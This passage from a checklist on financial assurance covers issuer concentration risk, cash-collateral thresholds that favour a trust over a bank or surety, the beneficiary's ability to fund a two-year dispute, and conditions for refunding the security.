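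6. **How much depends on one bank or surety?** Work out what the beneficiary would collect if the largest one failed or refused to pay.
7. **How much of the developer's cash backs the instrument, and can the issuer demand more?** At the rates used here, a trust is cheaper once a bank wants more than about 84 percent in cash. For a surety charging 5 percent, the limit is about 55 percent.
8. **Can the beneficiary afford to wait?** It needs enough money of its own to pay for lawyers, testing and monitoring for two years, or it may have to accept a poor settlement.
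9. **Who gets the refund, and on what conditions?** The money should go back only on a certificate of compliance, even if the developer has been sold or has closed.
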